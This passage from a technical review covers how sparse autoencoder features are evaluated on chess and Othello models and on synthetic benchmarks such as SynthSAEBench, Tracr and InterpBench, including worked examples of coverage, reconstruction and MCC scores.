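The invented example below has 100 positions, two facts and three features. Fact A is true in 20 of the positions and fact B in 40. Features 2 and 3 never fire on the same position.

| Feature | Fact it detects | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 18 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
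| 3 | B | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Coverage is the average of the best feature's score for each fact, here 0.84 and 0.40, which gives 0.62. Features 2 and 3 tie for fact B, so the SAE's coverage would not change if it lost feature 3.

For board reconstruction, feature 1 doesn't qualify because its precision is below 0.95. No qualifying feature predicts A, so the reconstruction misses all 20 cases. Features 2 and 3 qualify and together find 20 of the 40 cases of B, without any false alarms. Across all positions, there are 20 correct predictions and 60 true facts, so F1 is 40/80, or 0.50. Without feature 3, F1 would be 20/70, or 0.29.

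That 0.50 comes from pooling all the predictions before calculating F1, as Cao and colleagues do. Karvonen and colleagues calculate F1 for each board and then average the scores. If A and B are never true together, 60 positions each have one fact to find. The reconstruction gets 20 of these completely right and finds nothing in the other 40, so the average F1 over the 60 is 0.33. Pooling gives more weight to boards with many pieces to find, while averaging counts every board equally.

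Karvonen calls the minimum precision of 0.95 arbitrary in the post, but it strongly affects the score here. If it were 0.85, feature 1 would qualify and add 16 correct predictions and 2 false ones, raising the pooled score from 0.50 to 0.73. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that other ways of recovering the board could give qualitatively different results.

Feature 1 can also qualify if the firing threshold changes. Suppose that at t = 0.2 it fires on only 12 positions, always correctly, and features 2 and 3 fire as before. The pooled reconstruction score then rises to 0.70, but feature 1's F1 for fact A drops from 0.84 to 0.75, so coverage falls below 0.58. The best threshold for reconstruction may therefore not be the best for coverage.

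### Split concepts and unmatched features

The scores differ mainly when the SAE has split a concept among several features. If one feature fired on all 20 of the positions now divided between features 2 and 3, its F1 for B would be 0.67, and coverage would rise from 0.62 to 0.75, while reconstruction would stay the same. An SAE that needed 50 narrow features to detect a knight on f3 could reconstruct the knight's position as well as an SAE that needed only one, but its coverage for that fact would be poor.

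Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs score much higher on reconstruction than on coverage for the positions of pieces. They attribute this to the many features that detect combinations of pieces. A set of such features can recover most of the board even if none of them detects any single piece well.

A fact can also score higher on coverage than on reconstruction. For "the player to move can give check", the best feature has an F1 of 0.54, but the reconstruction score is only 0.27. Karvonen and colleagues explain that few features reach a precision of 0.95 for this fact. The 0.54 may not mean much, since a feature that always fired would match it if a check were available in 37% of positions.

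High coverage doesn't guarantee a separate feature for each fact either. When White castles on the king's side, the king goes to g1 and a rook to f1. Suppose the king is on g1 in 50 of 100 positions, and the rook is on f1 in 40 of those 50 and in none of the others. A single feature that fires on exactly those 40 has an F1 of 0.89 for the king and 1 for the rook. Coverage over the two facts is 0.94, even though no feature distinguishes them. Karvonen and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of monosemanticity (each feature having one meaning), but it is only a loose one.

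Neither score penalises features that match nothing on the list. Coverage uses only the best feature for each fact, and reconstruction uses only features that qualify for a fact. An SAE with 4,096 features could therefore score well on both even if most of its features were unintelligible. This leniency is reasonable, because a feature may represent something real that the researchers left off their list. But the scores therefore measure how much of the list the SAE has captured, not what share of its features a person could understand.

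The scores also don't measure how many features fire at once, so Karvonen and colleagues plot them against L0 and loss recovered. Both scores were best for SAEs that reconstructed activations well with few active features. These SAEs' features also made the most sense when the researchers inspected them by hand.

### Which squares and positions count

Karvonen and colleagues leave out pieces still on their starting squares. After each player has made two moves, at most four pieces have moved, so anyone who knows the move number can guess most of the board. A feature that fired only at the start of move 3 would very reliably indicate a white rook on a1, even if the model had not tracked any pieces.

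They tested the effect of this on an SAE from the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 with starting squares counted and 0.01 without them. Leaving out both starting squares and empty squares lowered a linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98. So the rule removes the credit for knowing the move number while keeping nearly all the credit for knowing the board.

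The strategy facts don't have the same protection. As a game goes on, players are more likely to have lost their queens or their right to castle, so a feature that tracks the move number can partly predict both. Castling also leaves an obvious mark in the transcript ("O-O").

Both scores ignore empty squares, which a model can identify in Othello without working out any captures.

However, Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation code still divides Othello coverage by 192, the number of facts including empty squares, even though only 128 can add to the score. The highest possible score is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. The 0.52 that Karvonen and colleagues report for their best Othello SAE is 78% of that maximum. The 0.99 they report for linear probes exceeds the maximum, so it can't be on the same scale, and the gap between the two is probably smaller than it looks.

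A chess list can have the same problem. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, which makes 32 of the 768 facts impossible, and another 32 describe pieces on their starting squares. Leaving all 64 in the divisor would cap coverage at about 0.92.

Karvonen and colleagues also use only positions in which White is about to move. They read the activation at the full stop after each move number, as in "2.Nf3". The board is well defined at that point, whereas partway through a move, at the "f" in "Nf3", it isn't clear whether the knight has moved yet. Using only White's turns also means that the model's "mine" is always white and "yours" is always black.

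For example, one of their features seems to fire when the opponent has a knight on the e-file, one square in front of the back rank. That is a black knight on e7 when White is to move and a white knight on e2 when Black is to move. On White's turns alone, the feature can be a clean detector of the black knight.

The researchers read activations only at full stops, so the scores ignore everything a feature does elsewhere in the transcript. Karvonen's post shows a feature for en passant, a special pawn capture, that fires only twice in one game, both times on a space. Both firings are correct, but neither would count.

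### Other versions of the calculation

The formulas work with any set of numbers you can compare with a threshold, not just SAE features, so Yang and colleagues apply them to the neurons inside their own chess models. This lets them compare a model designed to be interpretable with an SAE trained on an ordinary model.

*Playing Dumb* also finds the best feature for each fact, but it uses ROC-AUC instead of F1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a feature is stronger on a randomly chosen position where the fact is true than on one where it is false, counting ties as half. It needs no threshold, and a feature that is equally strong on every position gets 0.5, however common the fact is. The study uses 93 chess concepts, 64 of which are about piece locations.

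ROC-AUC can overrate features that detect rare facts. Suppose a fact is true in 10 of 1,000 positions, and a feature fires with equal strength on those 10 and on 90 others. Its ROC-AUC is 0.95, because it doesn't fire in most of the positions where the fact is false, but its F1 is only 0.18, because the fact is false in 90% of the positions where the feature does fire.

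## What did the board-game measurements find?

The first results were discouraging. In early 2024, a report on an AI research forum tested whether an SAE trained on an Othello model had learned features for the 192 possible facts about single squares (each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours"). A fact counted as found if some feature detected it with an AUROC (also called ROC-AUC) above 0.9; a useless feature scores 0.5. SAE features passed this test for only nine of the facts, while linear probes passed it for 180, all except the 12 about the four centre squares.

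All nine were about whether a square was empty, which a model can compute from whether anyone has played there. The best feature for the colour of a disc had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs never change colour. The SAE therefore had no good single feature for anything that depends on captures.

The count later rose to 33 of 180, mainly because the researcher tried earlier layers and let the SAE learn its encoder separately from its dictionary. The Othello model was rather weak, and its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. That probably wasn't the main problem, because another group reported very similar results on Li and colleagues' far more accurate Othello-GPT.

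The SAE may have learned patterns of discs instead of individual squares. One of its features fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. Suppose the model represents five such discs with five directions at right angles, each at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to 5 if the SAE has a separate feature for each disc, but only to √5, or about 2.24, if it has one feature for the whole line. Lines of one colour are common in Othello, so the penalty would favour learning a line as a single feature.

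A follow-up on the same forum changed how the SAE was made sparse. The SAE found 29 facts with the standard penalty, one with no penalty, and 45 when it kept the 70 strongest features and shrank the rest. The training method made a large difference, but even the best version missed three-quarters of the facts.

### The best scores in each game

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 features, compared with 1,024 in the first forum report. The table shows the best scores for detecting pieces on squares.

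| Score | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a random-weight model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Together, the features recover most of the board in both games, even though the best single feature for a typical chess fact is mediocre. This helps explain the low counts in the forum reports, which required one good detector per fact.

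Linear probes still do better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), especially in chess, though they have the advantage of being trained on labels. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs probably don't capture all the board information in the model.

The random-weight model shows how much of a score can arise without any learning. Its Othello coverage was 0.27, about 0.41 of the highest possible score on that scale, 0.667. On average, roughly half the squares are occupied, so a fact like "my disc is on D3" is true in about a quarter of positions. A feature that fired on every position would have an F1 of 0.40 for such a fact, so the SAE on the random model did about as well as a feature that always fires.

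Reconstruction is harder to pass this way because a feature counts only if it is right at least 95% of the time. That is probably why the trained chess model scores 0.85 and the random one only 0.01.

A tougher comparison is with the trained model's own neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen applied both scores to the neurons in the sixth layer's MLP block, without an SAE. The Othello neurons had surprisingly good coverage. The neurons also did well on reconstruction, but the SAEs did better. The neurons' good scores fit Singh and colleagues' finding that many Othello-GPT neurons follow simple rules about the board. An SAE's advantage over a random model partly reflects what the language model learned, so its advantage over neurons is a better guide to what the SAE itself adds.

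Karvonen also compared layers and found that probes, SAEs and neurons showed the same pattern of rising and falling board information in both games. The exception was one chess SAE, at layer 3, which scored very badly because fewer than 100 of its features ever fired.

The paper reports two sets of results for pieces on squares in chess. The best SAE scores are 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction in the main table, but 0.41 and 0.67 in an appendix table. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The probe and the random model have the same scores in both tables. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the tables used different SAEs rather than different scoring rules. The 0.18 gap in reconstruction is larger than many of the differences between methods that researchers later measured with this score.

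### Facts that a random model also gets right

The appendix also gives separate scores for the strategic facts. In each cell below, the first number is for the trained chess model and the second is for the random-weight model.

| Fact | Linear probe F1 | Best SAE coverage | Best SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Can give check | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
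| Has a queen | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| May still castle | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.75 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
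| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.36 |

The coverage of 0.96 for "has a queen" is unimpressive because the random model scored 0.93. The move number is a good predictor of whether players still have their queens, bishops and castling rights. Even a random network receives information about its position in the transcript, so an SAE can find a feature that fires early in the game.

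High reconstruction doesn't rule out such clues either. The random model reached 0.95 for the queen, because a feature that fires only in the first few moves can easily be right more than 95% of the time.

For "can give check", the trained model's coverage exceeds the random model's by only 0.02, so the best feature may have nothing to do with giving check. A linear probe scores 0.93 on the trained model and 0.19 on the random one. The trained model has most of this information, but no single SAE feature captures it well.

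Being in check shows the opposite pattern, with coverage of 1.00 for the trained model and 0.13 for the random one. The trained model has learned something, but what it learned may be very simple. Chess notation puts a plus sign after a move that gives check, as in "Qxd1+", and the researchers read the activation at the full stop just after the next move number. A feature that tracked whether the opponent's last move ended with a plus sign would score almost perfectly without representing the board. A random-weight baseline can't rule out this explanation, because a model also needs training to carry a plus sign forward a few characters.

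En passant is better evidence of board tracking. A player can make this capture only when the opponent has just moved a pawn two squares to land beside one of the player's pawns. The notation records the opponent's move but not where the player's pawns are. The trained model's coverage is 0.90, compared with 0.06 for the random model, so an SAE feature detects a relation between pieces that the latest move alone doesn't reveal.

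Some of the SAE's low scores may be due to how the model represents the board. Even probes score below 0.75 for forks, pins, ambiguous moves and captures of the queen, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent these facts linearly. The SAE's reconstruction score for queen captures is 0.62, close to the probe's 0.66, so the SAE missed little that the probe could find. This can't fully explain the SAE's score for forks, which is 0.13 compared with the probe's 0.68.

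### What the older measures missed

Karvonen and colleagues expected SAEs with 8,192 features to be better than SAEs with 4,096, because the larger ones have more room for separate concepts. The two sizes performed equally well on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger SAEs did better on coverage and board reconstruction. When the researchers plotted the new scores against L0, the points for the standard SAEs formed two roughly parallel lines, one for each size.

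Larger dictionaries have an advantage on coverage because it uses only the best feature for each fact. Adding features can never lower coverage, even if they are useless, and it creates more chances of a lucky match. Reconstruction is a stronger test because researchers choose the qualifying features on one set of games and score them on another. The larger SAEs did better on reconstruction too, so the improvement is probably real.

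It doesn't follow that larger dictionaries are better in every way, since they made feature absorption worse in SAEBench.

The old and new measures agreed about larger differences between SAEs. Both gave better scores to SAEs that reconstruct activations well with few active features, and both ranked the standard training method below the newer ones. They disagreed mainly about SAEs that scored equally well on L0 and loss recovered, which is where developers most need another measure. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem in SAEBench, where better scores on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

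### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also used the two scores to test a new way of training SAEs, which they call p-annealing. The standard penalty adds up the feature strengths. They replace it with

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)ᵖ

and lower p during training. When p is 1, this is the standard penalty. As p approaches 0, each active feature contributes about 1, whatever its strength, so the penalty approaches a count of active features. That count is what researchers wanted to reduce in the first place.

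Suppose one SAE represents an activation with a single feature of strength 4, and another uses four features of strength 1. At p = 1, both have a penalty of 4 (before multiplying by λ). At p = 0.2, the single feature has a penalty of 4^0.2, or about 1.32, while the four features still have a penalty of 4. The lower exponent therefore favours fewer features.

It also reduces the shrinkage of feature strengths. Lowering a strength from 4 to 3 cuts the standard penalty by 25%, but the penalty at p = 0.2 by only about 6%. Training therefore pushes the SAE much less to underestimate the strength of features that are clearly present.

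Training that starts with a low p tends to get stuck in a poor solution, so Karvonen and colleagues keep p at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they adjust λ at each step to keep the total penalty on recent data about the same.

The main alternative was the gated SAE, which deals with shrinkage by applying the sparsity penalty only to the part of the encoder that determines whether a feature is active. A separate part estimates the feature's strength. A gated SAE needs 50% more computation each time it processes an activation.

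P-annealing and gated SAEs both beat standard training. According to Karvonen and colleagues, standard SAEs with p-annealing had coverage comparable to that of gated SAEs, although in chess the gated SAEs had higher loss recovered. Elsewhere in the paper they say that p-annealing clearly improves on gated SAEs on the new scores, and Karvonen writes in a post that p-annealed SAEs typically performed best. Researchers can also combine the two methods, so some of the best p-annealed SAEs may be gated as well. The evidence is mainly scatterplots in which each point is one SAE, and small differences could be noise. A cautious reading is that p-annealing makes standard SAEs roughly as good as gated ones with two-thirds of the computation.

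The improvement in coverage is slightly surprising, because a lower p should favor features for whole patterns even more, which would hurt coverage. In the example of five white discs in a line, replacing five features with one reduces the penalty from 5 to 2.24 under the standard penalty, and from 5 to about 1.17 at p = 0.2. Perhaps cleaner features helped coverage more than this effect hurt it.

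### Later SAE designs

Cao and colleagues later applied the same scores to eight SAE designs on Othello-GPT, including four from the original study. Coverage reached only about 0.5, so the newer designs didn't improve much on the original best of 0.52. That result is better than it looks because the ceiling is 0.667.

They then chose one SAE of each design with a similar level of sparsity, between 184 and 260 active features. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so an SAE's L0 is a poor guide to how much of the board its features reveal. The comparison between designs is not entirely fair, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and were trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones. They also picked each SAE by sparsity rather than score.

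Cao and colleagues used these SAEs to detect illegal moves. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and measured how far the model's activation moved from each turn to the next. Unusually short steps suggested an illegal move. This signal had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the feature strengths of a gated SAE. Some, but not all, of the other SAEs also improved on the raw activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test games, so the SAE recovered only part of the available signal. However, the step-length method needed no examples of illegal moves for training.

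### Networks built to be easier to read

Yang and colleagues used coverage and reconstruction to test whether a chess model could have readable neurons without an SAE. They first made the MLP blocks wider. A model with 8,192 neurons per block reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 features trained on a narrower model. The two systems had similar total parameter counts, but the wider model had twice as many candidate detectors, which helps raise coverage.

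They then built MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. MoE-X has eight experts and sends each token to the two predicted to have the fewest active neurons. Its experts also use ReLU, which leaves most of their neurons at zero.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
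| Ordinary model (GPT-2 style) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary model, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-HD | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from an ordinary model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet were designed to give neurons clearer meanings, but both scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to re-examine claims that a design is more interpretable. The low scores could also mean that these designs produce clear neurons for things other than pieces on squares, which the scores would not measure.

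MoE-X's reconstruction score of 0.840 is close to the best chess SAE's 0.85, and MoE-X loses no accuracy because its activations don't have to be replaced with an approximation. But it reached 0.840 only when it started from the weights of an ordinary trained model. When trained from scratch, it scored 0.657, slightly below an ordinary model trained for longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each expert being trained on only a fraction of the data.

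The fairest comparison for MoE-X is with the Switch Transformer, which also has eight experts and uses two at a time. MoE-X has almost the same coverage but much better reconstruction. Most of that gain comes from ReLU. Adding ReLU to the Switch design raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while adding only MoE-X's new way of choosing experts raised it to 0.740. In an ordinary model, ReLU slightly lowered both coverage and reconstruction, so it doesn't reliably improve them by itself.

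Coverage also kept rising during training after the ordinary model's prediction error levelled off. Two models that predict moves equally well can therefore differ in how readable their neurons are, and a comparison between designs can be misleading if one was trained for longer.

### Starting from the features

Coverage starts with a list of facts and looks for features that match them. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, started with each feature instead and looked for a rule that predicts when it fires. The rules were decision trees built from yes-or-no facts about the game. This tests what share of a dictionary's features can be described this way, which coverage and reconstruction don't measure.

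Zhang trained a six-layer model on Othello with a six-by-six board, then trained two kinds of sparse dictionary for each layer. One was an SAE, which describes the information present at some point in the model. The other was a transcoder, which describes what an MLP block computes by taking the block's input and imitating its output with a sparse set of features. With either kind in place, the model's legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% originally.

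Decision trees predicted 58.1% of the transcoder features in the first layer with an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last layer. For SAE features, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Many early features probably follow simple rules because they reflect things close to the input, such as which move a player has just made. Later layers combine this information, and a short rule about the board may no longer describe the result.

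Zhang also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees, to see whether single trees were too simple. For more than 70% of features, one tree worked well, though "well" must be a looser standard here than an F1 of 0.99, which few features in the last layer met. Another 13–20% lacked adequate descriptions because the list of game facts didn't include the facts needed to describe them. For these features, a longer list might help more than a more powerful classifier.

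Different dictionaries can preserve a model's predictions equally well and still divide its activations into different features. So although the dictionaries preserve the model's accuracy well, this doesn't establish Zhang's claim that the remaining uninterpretable features result from the model's own representations rather than poor training. In six experiments, changing selected features altered the model's predictions. This is evidence that the model uses those features, but it doesn't show that another dictionary would have left the same features unexplained.

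## What do tests with planted or simulated ground truth add?

When an SAE does badly on a chess fact such as a fork, researchers can't tell from the board whether the SAE missed a feature or the model doesn't have one. They can avoid this problem by setting the ground truth themselves. They simulate activations from features they made up, build networks that follow a known program, or train a language model to have a specific odd habit.

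The table lists the main kinds of test, roughly from the most artificial to the least.

| System | What researchers know for certain | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated activations | every feature's direction and when it is active | real models also store features as directions, with similar overlaps and firing rates |
| Transformer compiled from a program | every step and where it happens | methods that work here also work on trained networks |
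| Transformer trained to follow a circuit | the intended circuit, and that it passes specific tests | no other component matters outside those tests |
| Language model with very few active neurons | the exact vectors that make up each MLP output | each neuron is a meaningful feature |
| Ordinary model on a labelled task | the relevant facts about each sentence | the model represents those facts separately |
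| Language model with a planted quirk | the training data and the resulting behaviour | the quirk resembles one that arises naturally |

### Simulated activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data as well as on real models. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

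When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a second version of the test, a few features were common and most were rare, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

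TopK keeps the 20 strongest features for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions. The true number of active features varied, usually between about 15 and 25, so an exact match to the data doesn't explain TopK's success.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions. Given 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any activation will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves less than 10%. A dictionary with no correct directions could therefore explain about 90% of the variance, given a careful enough search for which directions to use. An SAE's encoder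 can't search that carefully, but explaining 67% of the variance is still no evidence that the directions are right.

However, these data are very crowded. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference gives a typical inactive feature a false reading about 45% as strong as a real one. Because there are more than 3,000 inactive features, dozens will look fully active at any moment.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and less crowded simulation, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once, and a typical false reading is about 20% as strong as a real one. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, a golden retriever is always a dog, and a dog is never a bird. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have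 4,096 features, fewer than the simulation, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it.

To score a dictionary, they pair each of its directions with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The score, called the mean correlation coefficient or MCC, is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/4,096) Σ |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)|

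Here wⱼ is a direction in the SAE's dictionary and dᵢ is the true direction paired with it. Suppose an SAE has two directions, the first with a similarity of 0.8 to feature A and 0.6 to feature B, and the second with 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. If both could pair with A, the average would be 0.75. But each feature can pair with only one direction, so the best arrangement pairs the first with B and the second with A, which averages 0.65. This rule prevents an SAE from getting full credit for several copies of one feature. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15.

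Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also calculate an F1 score for how well each SAE feature detects the true feature it most resembles. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. These SAEs select features one at a time, subtracting each before selecting the next, much as in the calculation above. When the researchers fit the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations even better while their MCC and F1 scores fell, because with more overlap between features, more wrong directions happen to improve reconstruction.

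Shi and colleagues point out that a recovery score also depends on the matching rule. A direction with a similarity of 0.79 adds nothing to a score with a cut-off of 0.8, but MCC gives it most of the credit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that the usual cut-off method is correlational, so a feature can pass even if nobody has tested what it does. SynthSAEBench's two scores, MCC and F1, can also peak at different values of L0. Knowing every true feature therefore doesn't give researchers a single measure of how good an SAE is.

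### What failure on simulated data means

The main objection to simulated data is that it builds in the structure that SAEs look for, while a language model might store some concepts in another form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and add that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, so nobody knows how to set those numbers in a simulation.

They reply that failure is still informative. The simulation stores concepts as directions by construction, yet the best SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present. When SAEs perform poorly on language models, a common defence is that the models may not store concepts as directions. That can't explain the shortfall in the simulation, so at least some of it must come from the SAEs or how researchers train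 them.

That answers the defence, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and call the benchmark a "lower-bound test", meaning that an SAE design that fails on it has little hope of working on a real model. This follows only if the simulation is no harder than a real model in other ways, and it might be harder. The simulated directions are random, whereas a language model could learn to keep features that often occur together from overlapping. The crowding in Korznikov and colleagues' data may also be much worse than in a trained network.

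Some evidence suggests that SynthSAEBench is realistic enough to be useful. It reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but find good features. The ranking of SAE designs also stayed much the same when the researchers changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they fired and how deep the feature hierarchies were. But the researchers included hierarchies and correlations partly because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with them, so some of the agreement with language models was to be expected.

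### Checking the proxies against known features

Simulated features can also test the measures that researchers use on language models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and invented tasks to match three measures in SAEBench. A sparse probing task, for instance, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Other tasks use combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a concept that people have a word for may not be a single feature in the model.

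Chanin then checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC also did better on each measure. The table gives the rank correlations. As a control, Chanin repeated some tasks with rare features that the SAEs probably had no room to learn. A good measure of an SAE's features should show little or no positive correlation on those tasks.

| Measure | Correlation with MCC | Same, for features the SAEs had no room for |
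|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features, does fairly well, but it is more useful for identifying a bad SAE than for choosing between two good ones. With 16 features, accuracy on single-feature tasks was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

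TPP, which tests whether switching off features harms one classifier more than others, had essentially no correlation with MCC at its usual setting of ten features. The correlation was higher at 500 features but higher still in the control, so TPP must be affected by something other than whether the SAE has learned the features in question.

SCR tests whether switching off features removes a bias. At its usual setting, it looks acceptable except on a perfect SAE. Chanin built one whose 4,096 features had exactly the right directions and strengths, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so switching off ten also removes information that the classifier should keep. SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the simulation.

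This is the most direct evidence against TPP and SCR, and it is consistent with their strange behaviour during training on a real model. The evidence for sparse probing is weaker, because passing a test on simulated data doesn't show that a measure works on text. Chanin also couldn't test automated interpretation or RAVEL, because simulated features have no meaning for a judge to describe and there is no language model whose answers researchers could edit.

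### Networks that follow a known program

Simulated activations contain features but no computation. To test methods that explain how a network reaches its answer, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program directly into transformer weights.

One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise. An attention block then averages those marks over all the positions so far. Because this mechanism is known, an interpretability method that produced a different explanation of the network would be wrong.

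The drawback is that compiled networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share any directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions and training the compressed network to match the original's output at every layer. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layers and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate slot for each possible position. The network had become more realistic, but the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

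Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train networks to follow a known circuit instead of compiling them. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they copy that component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's prediction. They also copy activations between runs for components outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, the components outside the circuit did part of the computation.

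The 16 main models passed both kinds of test every time on new inputs, and their weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks far more than Tracr's do. But when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of copying activations between runs, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". The effect could also be an artefact of zeroing, which many researchers consider unreliable. Either way, they know for certain only which tests the circuit passes.

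The benchmark did produce a clearer ranking of methods for finding circuits automatically. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. On these models ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). However, the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every test. The small gradients may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on an ordinary network, although another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

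Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these tiny networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. The networks' small gradients are a reason to doubt this, because they may make the networks harder to analyse in one respect despite their size. The team didn't use the networks to test SAEs because each one performs only one task and so has too few features to draw conclusions from.

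*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the same collection to test whether an AI agent, given the location of a circuit, can work out what each component does. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, and the correct answers come from the original programs.

### A language model with known parts

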